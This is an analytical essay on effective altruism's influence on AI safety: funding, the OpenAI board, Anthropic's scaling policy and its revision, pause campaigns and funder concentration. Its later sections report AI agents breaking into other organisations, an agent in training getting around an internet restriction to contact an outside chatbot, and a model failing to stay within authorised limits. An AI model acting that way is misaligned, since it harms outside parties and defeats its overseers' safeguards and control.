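Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* why the organisation had chosen to build a research field. Nobody can test several approaches on the long-term future and keep the one that works, but a funder can at least track how many good researchers a field has.

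Measured by the number of people working on AI safety and governance, the programme has done well. In 2018 Garfinkel thought fewer than a hundred people worked on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. Stephen McAleese, in a 2025 analysis, estimated about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Garfinkel and McAleese define the field differently, but the growth is too large for that to explain.

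Some of the early grants went to well-known academics, the largest to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, entered a partnership with OpenAI, and planned fellowships for doctoral students. Dewey was much less confident about policy, and said his organisation was "not really sure how to build this field".

The movement's money and people also helped start some of the independent evaluators. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded and Open Philanthropy supported. METR and Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had staff ready to investigate the July attack within weeks. METR's work at Anthropic gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked. But an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can publish only what the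 company allows, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

The movement's role in government institutes is less direct. Britain set up its publicly funded AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States created its own soon afterwards and appointed Christiano as its head of AI safety. Early funding helped create a supply of people and tests that governments could use, but politicians decided to set up the institutes when ChatGPT was already in the news.

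Employing more safety researchers does not necessarily make AI systems safer. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people to work on safety, yet AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations in 2026. Without those employees, the incidents might have been worse, or the companies might have felt less sure of their precautions and moved more slowly.

### What would have happened anyway

To judge the movement's early work on AI, we would need to know what the field would look like without it. Bengio's case shows why this is difficult. Open Philanthropy funded his group in 2017, and he later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about extinction from AI. But he attributes his change of mind largely to ChatGPT, so he might have given the same warning without the grant.

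Dewey praised a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that trained AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour. He said much of it was related to Christiano's ideas, but that Open Philanthropy had neither funded it nor played a direct role. The technique later helped make ChatGPT useful, so companies had a commercial reason to develop it, and critics had grounds to argue that safety research speeds up AI development.

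Early funding may mostly have sped up work that would have happened anyway. McAleese's figures imply that the AI safety field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the field would have been two years behind without early funding, it would have had about 560 people in 2025 instead of 1,100. The value of those two years still depends on the forecasts. They would be very valuable if AI takes over AI research in 2027, but much less valuable if AGI arrives in 2050, because latecomers would have had plenty of time to catch up.

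Funders could help narrow the disagreement by comparing applicants who barely won a fellowship with those who barely missed one. If most of the rejected applicants ended up in AI safety anyway, the fellowships changed little, but if they went into unrelated work, the programme probably gave the field researchers it would not otherwise have had. Historians could also trace the origins of the tests that governments and companies use now. The case for early preparation would be stronger if many of the tests came from groups that only the movement would fund, and if those tests had led a developer to fix or withhold a dangerous model. It would be weaker if company engineers had developed the same tests independently to protect their products.

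Japan, Singapore and South Korea also set up AI safety institutes in 2024, although effective altruism has a much smaller presence there. This is only weak evidence that governments would have acted without the movement, because the three countries were following Britain and the United States, where people connected with it had advised officials and supplied staff. Their institutes may therefore owe something to that early work.

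## Whether to work with AI companies or oppose them

Some of the people and money that effective altruists put into AI safety went to the companies building advanced AI. Members still argue bitterly about whether this was wise. Many on both sides think AI could kill everyone. Supporters want careful people inside the companies, where they can influence decisions, while critics think those people help build the technology they fear.

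### The case for working inside

Open Philanthropy (2017) made the case for working with AI companies when it explained why it was giving money to OpenAI. It expected that the few companies working towards transformative AI and employing top researchers would be essential to reducing the risk. These companies could make safety research respectable, offer careers in it, and shape policy once transformative AI seemed near. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks.

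Insiders can also show that a precaution is practical. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because burdensome measures that achieve little turn people against safety work. He thinks small improvements are worth having because he rejects the view that disaster is almost certain without dramatically better precautions. People who hold that view will see little value in most of what insiders achieve.

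### The case for opposing the companies

In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace objected that people who worried about AI would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have also largely avoided human cloning without a treaty to stop them.

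She has often heard that campaigning for a slowdown would be "defecting" against friends at AI companies. She replies that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that they have no moral right to endanger it. She doesn't think safety advocates are cooperating if they keep quiet while companies build dangerous systems.

Grace also doubts that a careful developer has to race. In one of her games, two players each choose whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. But if either builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. The table gives your payoff.

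| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Only you build | Both build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Whatever your rival does, it is better to build in the first row and to hold back in the last. At any chance between 45% and 90%, including 50%, it is better to do the same as your rival.

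Grace notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. Suppose each player would lose 1,000 units. If your rival holds back, you should too whenever the chance of destruction is above about 0.9%. But if your rival builds, you should still build unless the chance is above 90%, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Insiders at Anthropic reason in much the same way when they say that others will build AI anyway. Their critics think another strong competitor adds to the danger by making everyone hurry.

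In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, your rival cares only about speed, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and your safety work helps your rival half as much as it helps you. Your best choice in this example is to work only on safety, even though you are certain to lose the race. Grace calls these models flawed and says the answer changes with the numbers.

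Insiders could accept her example and reply that useful safety research requires access to the most advanced models. Grace particularly doubts the value of having the right people present when superhuman AI is switched on, because their values make little difference if nobody can control it. She adds that she would still give up a lot to be there to try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this reasoning furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what goals result, and that a first failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. On this view, a well-meaning company is as dangerous as a reckless one. They want a worldwide ban, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips, and governments willing to destroy a data centre that breaks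 the rules.

Holly Elmore has tried to build a public movement for a pause in AI development. She organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities before founding PauseAI US, which lobbies politicians and organises volunteers. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defines a pause as global and indefinite, covering any AI more advanced than today's. Her Future of Life Institute profile quotes her as saying it should last until there is "representative oversight" of the technology.

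Elmore thinks people who join AI companies soon adopt their employers' outlook and help one another justify it. When Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced he was moving to Anthropic, her one-word response was "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. In *Influence from within on AI doesn’t work so bye bye*, she wrote that she had been a hypocrite for telling others they could not change AI companies from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She then left the forum, saying she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab.

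One reader replied that he had given PauseAI $30,000 and did not deserve to be dismissed. Another quoted a survey of EA Forum users in which 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one after a particular event or threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up in a safe American lab. The respondents may not be typical, but if the figures are roughly right, Elmore disagrees less with the forum's users than with the people who fund and lead the movement.

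Elmore makes that charge in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, where she says Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause in 2023 because refusing served Anthropic's interests. But a funder could also refuse because it believed a pause would fail or do harm. One reader replied that the disagreement came from different estimates of how the public would respond, how much useful work insiders can do, and how likely doom is. Elmore answered that effective altruists rejected a pause mainly to protect their reputation and access within the industry.

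Public campaigns also have risks, because organisers cannot choose everyone who joins. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI condemned an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server.

### Pausing now or later

MacAskill favours slowing AI down, but in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he explained why an immediate pause was not his main demand. He would slow development once AI systems were doing AI research themselves. By then researchers could use AI to help with safety, more people would understand the danger, and the models available for study would closely resemble the dangerous ones. He suggested that a panel including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and perhaps some sceptics could declare that an intelligence explosion had begun, and countries would then meet to decide what to do.

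He thinks a ban on new training runs before that point could do harm. China, Meta and xAI would catch up with the leaders, whom he considers surprisingly sensible. Companies could keep buying chips during the ban, so if one of them broke the ban, AI would improve faster than before. He would even like better algorithms sooner, so that AI starts to automate research while it has fewer chips to use. Limiting the supply of chips seems more promising to him, though those behind would still catch up.

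He also thinks less demanding measures are much more likely to happen. For example, the US government could require every leading developer to have a constitution that sets out what its AI is supposed to do, and to give the government strong evidence that the AI follows it and has no hidden goals. He does support preparing for a later pause, for instance by tracking how many chips exist.

MacAskill's advice depends on recognising when to slow down. If METR's November estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is correct, that time may already have come, and he and the pause campaigners disagree less about timing than they did in February. They would still disagree about whether the leading companies deserve their lead.

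### The OpenAI grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI.

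Open Philanthropy also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These relationships helped the two organisations communicate but made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI mainly gained the approval of a respected safety funder. For comparison, PauseAI US now has three staff and expects to spend $440,000 a year, less than a twentieth of what the grant provided OpenAI annually.

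Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, says in a comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz adds that it is hard to show what any board member changed. That encouragement may well have been useful, but it falls short of the concrete changes Open Philanthropy had hoped for. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI also set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

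Moskovitz considers it a misunderstanding that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the money and already had other wealthy backers. But OpenAI has said its nonprofit received about $130 million in total donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter. Critics can reasonably say that the grant helped OpenAI grow and look responsible, though Microsoft soon invested far more.

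### Anthropic's founding

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so a safety-minded company had to build such models. They also hoped that rivals would copy its good practices.

Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021. It raised $124 million, some of it from Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His companies supplied about $500 million of that, which was about 70% of the money raised in the two rounds combined. After his exchange FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion.

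Anthropic had trained a version of its Claude model by spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for research instead of releasing it. The company later explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It probably gave up a chance to be first in a huge market, and its decision is among the best evidence that safety-minded leaders behave differently. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once others had similar products, and has since become one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

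Supporters of Anthropic think the industry would be racing anyway and is better off with a careful company among the leaders. Opponents think it adds a competitor and lets idealistic engineers feel good about joining the race. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's research and example reduce it by 1 percentage point. If an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by 2 points, and competition from Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months, the gain and the loss cancel out, though nobody has measured either effect.

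The movement's early investors also lost whatever leverage they had. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, nearly six times what the company had raised in its first two funding rounds combined.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Its power to dismiss the chief executive was, in principle, the strongest power insiders had. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

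Two of the four OpenAI board members who removed Sam Altman as chief executive had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

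Opponents of the insider strategy conclude that formal power is useless once employees and investors have enough money at stake. Defenders can answer that the board handled the dismissal badly and barely explained it. OpenAI later said a law firm's review found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the board could not have supervised safety properly even before the crisis.

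Safety staff did not gain influence afterwards. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and the team's other leader, Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

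Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Christiano, a supporter of responsible scaling policies, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good one could cut AI risk perhaps tenfold, though he worried that developers might not adopt or follow them. One commenter called the estimate "wild". Christiano thought a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk much further, but that the world was not united enough to impose one.

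Anthropic (2026) reports that some of these hopes came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the EU later began to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also built filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and activated these and other stricter safeguards in May 2025.

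Karnofsky is sure that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse in this way without something like the policy. Engineers had to build the filters into every product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment made it easier to get their help. He is less sure that this was the best use of everyone's time.

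The commitments failed where keeping them would have required the most sacrifice. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. The safeguards required at those thresholds might have had to withstand attacks by governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the policy had given the company an incentive to underestimate the danger.

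On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. By July it had revised the new version four times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

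Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. They later became more positive, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they preferred honesty about its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

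Karnofsky says he never meant such policies to make one company stop while others carried on, and regrets that Anthropic gave that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found this hard to reconcile with an earlier statement of the idea, which included a promise to delay development "if needed" with no stated condition about rivals. The first version of Anthropic's policy did contain an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, so it was reasonable for readers in 2023 to take the promise at face value. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024.

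The policy's history supports a modest version of the case for working inside AI companies. Staff used a public commitment to win safeguards that cost money and annoyed customers. But when the commitment might have stopped the company from training better models, a leading insider argued for removing it. Elmore would say this proves her point, while Karnofsky thinks the commitment never protected anyone because no company would have kept it.

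### The training pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Within months, two companies stopped some of their work, though only after their AI agents had broken into other organisations.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In a September post, "Path to Astra", it added that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

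OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

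Insiders can point to the shelved release as the kind of decision they hoped to influence. Staff tested a model, found a problem, and the company gave up a valuable launch. The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop on its own.

Opponents can reply that the companies acted only after attacking outsiders, chose how long to stop, and would decide for themselves when it was safe to continue. The August pauses lasted weeks, whereas Elmore wants an indefinite one. The pauses also do not clearly favour the movement's preferred company, since the most extensive one was at OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left and where the 2023 board had lost its fight. The companies could have made the same decisions out of fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, without any help from safety staff.

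### Evidence that would settle the quarrel

The most useful evidence would be a record of decisions at each company, showing who first proposed a delay, how much money it was expected to cost, and whether executives accepted it before or after the public learned of the problem. Elmore would be wrong about influence from within if safety staff often persuaded executives to give up large sums when nobody outside was watching, and largely right if they mostly succeeded only when a measure cost little. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could collect this evidence, provided the companies let them publish it.

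Investigators would also need to know what happens when such people leave. OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded researchers around the end of 2020 and again in 2024. If the company soon began approving releases they would have blocked, their presence had mattered. The comparison would be imperfect because competition was growing over the same period.

The damage that insiders may do is harder to measure. Researchers could check whether rivals brought their releases forward in response to Anthropic's, and ask engineers who joined Anthropic what they would have done otherwise. Hiring them added little to the race if most would have gone to a less careful company, but a good deal if they would have stayed out of AI.

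Pause campaigners should face similar tests. One forum reader asked Elmore what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost. Elmore argues that campaigns can help without winning a full pause, because they make weaker rules seem moderate. Researchers could test this by comparing the votes of legislators from districts where volunteers lobbied with those of legislators from similar districts where they did not.

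Some people could work with AI companies while others oppose them. Grace makes a related point about people who ask what "we" should do, as if only the AI safety community could act. Even if that community needs the companies' goodwill, others can campaign against the companies. This division of labour would fail if insiders and their funders discouraged the campaigners, as Elmore says they do. Funders could answer her by publishing their reasons for rejecting applications from pause groups and disclosing any financial or family ties they have to the companies those groups oppose.

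## Who pays, who decides and who may dissent

A group that campaigns against AI companies can survive one funder's refusal if it has others to ask, but AI safety has few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies most of the field's philanthropic money and gets most of its own from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics think a question that concerns everyone should not depend so heavily on a few donors and their staff, and they can object to this without believing in a secret campaign.

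### The largest funder

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given the field about $330 million in total by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's scholarly history, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. These cover technical safety, security, and recruiting and training new people. In August 2026 alone Coefficient committed $352 million, more than it had given in all the years up to 2023.

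The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people who want to apply for grants or donate, allows a comparison with other funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
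| Six smaller funders | $29 million | about $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 (about 70% using its own, lower figure) and will supply about 56% in 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

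Coefficient's share is falling, but its grants will more than double, so it is losing little influence. The other funders are also less independent than they look. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Moskovitz both contributed to Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. The OpenAI Foundation brings in new money, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving accepted that the concentration of funding is a problem and that other donors could correct its "blind spots". For example, it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had acted sooner. It also said that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, sometimes turns down opportunities that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding. Some conservative policy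 groups, for instance, may not suit Good Ventures. The staff therefore have a lot of influence, but the donors can refuse grants.

Coefficient now recruits other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). But many of these donors rely on Coefficient's advice about where to give, so they may not add independent opinions.

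A donor's opinions matter more in AI safety than in malaria prevention. Researchers can count malaria deaths, but funders of AI safety have to rely on indirect measures. Campos and Schiff point out that which measure funders choose depends on their view of the problem. For example, Coefficient Giving lists a training programme called MATS among its successes. MATS says that 80% of its graduates go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who opposes working for those companies, would count some of those graduates as failures.

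Coefficient also pays for much of the evidence in the debate. In 2026 its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A funder that considers AI dangerous will presumably prefer researchers who look for danger, and people who expect little danger may never apply, though that doesn't make the funded researchers' findings wrong.

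### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the movement briefly seemed to have a second very large donor. That February Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX announced the Future Fund, which MacAskill helped to lead. By the start of September the fund had promised $160 million in grants, including about $30 million for work related to AI.

The New York Times counted more than $530 million in AI grants and investments from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to more than 70 companies, laboratories, think tanks and individuals. About $500 million of that was their investment in Anthropic. The grants were much smaller, such as $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center and $2 million for the company that runs LessWrong.

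FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. MacAskill and the fund's other leaders resigned, saying they had fundamental questions about whether the business behind it was legitimate. Some grantees had received only part of what the fund had promised, and others feared that FTX's creditors would demand the money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay FTX's estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

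TIME reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of the movement's leaders about him years earlier. They had complained about his honesty and management at his trading firm, Alameda, so their warnings could not have revealed the later fraud at FTX. But the warnings still gave the leaders good reason to ask more questions before helping him give away money under the movement's name.

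Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (WFTV, November 2026). That may be true of animal charities, but three years after FTX failed, AI safety still got roughly 70% of its philanthropic money from a single funder.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic could soon be a much larger source of donations. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. WFTV values this pledge at $112 billion at the initial share price of $83. The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion.

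The figure has already changed a great deal. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated earlier in 2026 that the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its journalists are writing about their funder's own field. By 24 November Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

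The founders' pledge is only one of several promises:

| Promise | Estimated value | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | No fixed dates or recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | A first commitment of $200 million to study AI's effects on workers |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
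| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | These depend on employees keeping their pledges |

The last three values are TechCrunch's estimates, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Very little of this money has reached a charity. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but not from the fund.

The founders could also keep control of Anthropic after giving their wealth away. Their pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report on the share listing, *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. A special class of shares gives them 50.1% of the votes collectively, and a founder who gave away 98% of his or her ordinary shares would still help decide how to use those votes. Anthropic also owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, so no independent owner could overrule its choice of causes. The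 company has, however, barred the fund's shares from supporting political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

It is unclear how much of the money will go to effective altruist causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of it would. But Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of just over 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and the company now employs about 5,300 people. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children. Even so, a tenth of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would provide about $1.1 billion a year for AI safety, roughly what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

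Such donations would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on people who own shares in an AI company. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers of its work should have no financial interest in the company. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic employees could be "a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

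Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes one conflict of interest, but the non-profit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

### Money and policy in Washington

Donors also pay for people who advise governments. Open Philanthropy provided most of the money for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies and pays their salaries, and that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Politico found Horizon's AI fellows in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the staff of two congressional committees that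 were working on AI rules.

Critics told Politico that the fellows would distract lawmakers from present harms. An official at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows in Congress should not work on subjects where their funders have policy interests. Such outside funding is common, however. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not show that any of them had changed a bill to suit a donor.

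Politico's next report, in December 2023, came closer to showing influence. It said that the RAND Corporation had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Biden's officials could have rejected RAND's advice, though, and they may have wanted such rules anyway.

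Employees of AI companies have also begun giving to election campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed federal records up to the end of March 2026. The records listed 302 donations by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 by OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Such records can contain mistakes, and one donor was still listed under OpenAI after moving to Anthropic.

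Anthropic employees who donated gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies only about 70 donors. About a third of their money went to two candidates. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's, received more than $110,000. Each person may give a candidate only $3,500 per election, so the donors' influence comes from many well-paid colleagues giving to the same candidates. Anthropic said its employees donate as private citizens.

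These direct donations are small beside the $25 million that AI-related super PACs, which may raise unlimited money, had directed to races by then. Some of these groups want stricter AI rules and others want looser ones. Leading the Future, which supports faster AI development, spent millions against Bores. But Transformer notes that candidates control direct donations, whereas super PACs cannot coordinate their advertising with a campaign.

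### Criticism of the field's methods

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, published the best-known criticism from within the field, "Democratising Risk", in December 2021. They examine the assumptions in the field's founding texts and argue that a small, unrepresentative group built the field on transhumanism, utilitarianism and strong longtermism, a combination they call the "techno-utopian approach".

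Cremer and Kemp object, among other things, to defining existential risk as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Someone who fears extinction but doesn't want to settle space may not consider a small, stable population on Earth a catastrophe. They therefore want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of what future would be best.

They also think the usual methods are too narrow. Researchers look for single dangers that could kill everyone and rank them by rough personal estimates of probability. This can miss how several smaller disasters might combine, or why some societies are more fragile than others. Since everyone would bear the risk, Cremer and Kemp want many more people to help decide which risks are acceptable.

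More democratic control would not necessarily mean less concern about AI. Most Americans polled by Ipsos in March wanted AI development to slow down, while Elmore says the movement's largest funder refused even to explore a pause. But voters have not studied the subject, and people in other countries and future generations cannot vote in American elections.

In a post on the EA Forum, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had urged her and Kemp not to publish, often because they feared offending the field's funders. She said she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. This is Cremer's account of private conversations, and some of those scholars may simply have thought the paper was weak. If her account is accurate, donors may discourage criticism without threatening anyone, because people who need grants will guess what donors dislike.

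Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the same community from outside in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They analysed web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. For example, someone might enter the field through a career guide, read a forecast that calls AI urgent, and then write a prize essay for judges who share that view.

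A qualitative study like this can show how ideas spread, but not how many members hold them or whether they are true. Physicists also train their successors, cite one another and award prizes, but they can check their theories with experiments, and AI safety researchers cannot yet check a forecast of extinction. Campos and Schiff add that researchers in the field often share their work on forums without formal peer review. In its early years, the field had to fund people without established credentials because no university taught the subject.

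After FTX collapsed, members made similar complaints. In January 2023 an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs posted a long essay, "Doing EA Better", calling for more varied funders, more outside expertise, openness about conflicts of interest, and experiments with more democratic grantmaking. The group said its members stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. This is evidence that some members felt unable to speak freely, but it doesn't show that anyone would have punished them.

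### How the movement has answered

Defenders rightly say that the movement has no central authority to reform, and that nobody can expel a member or order a charity to change its priorities. But a large funder can influence an organisation without formal authority over it, because the organisation needs money to pay its staff.

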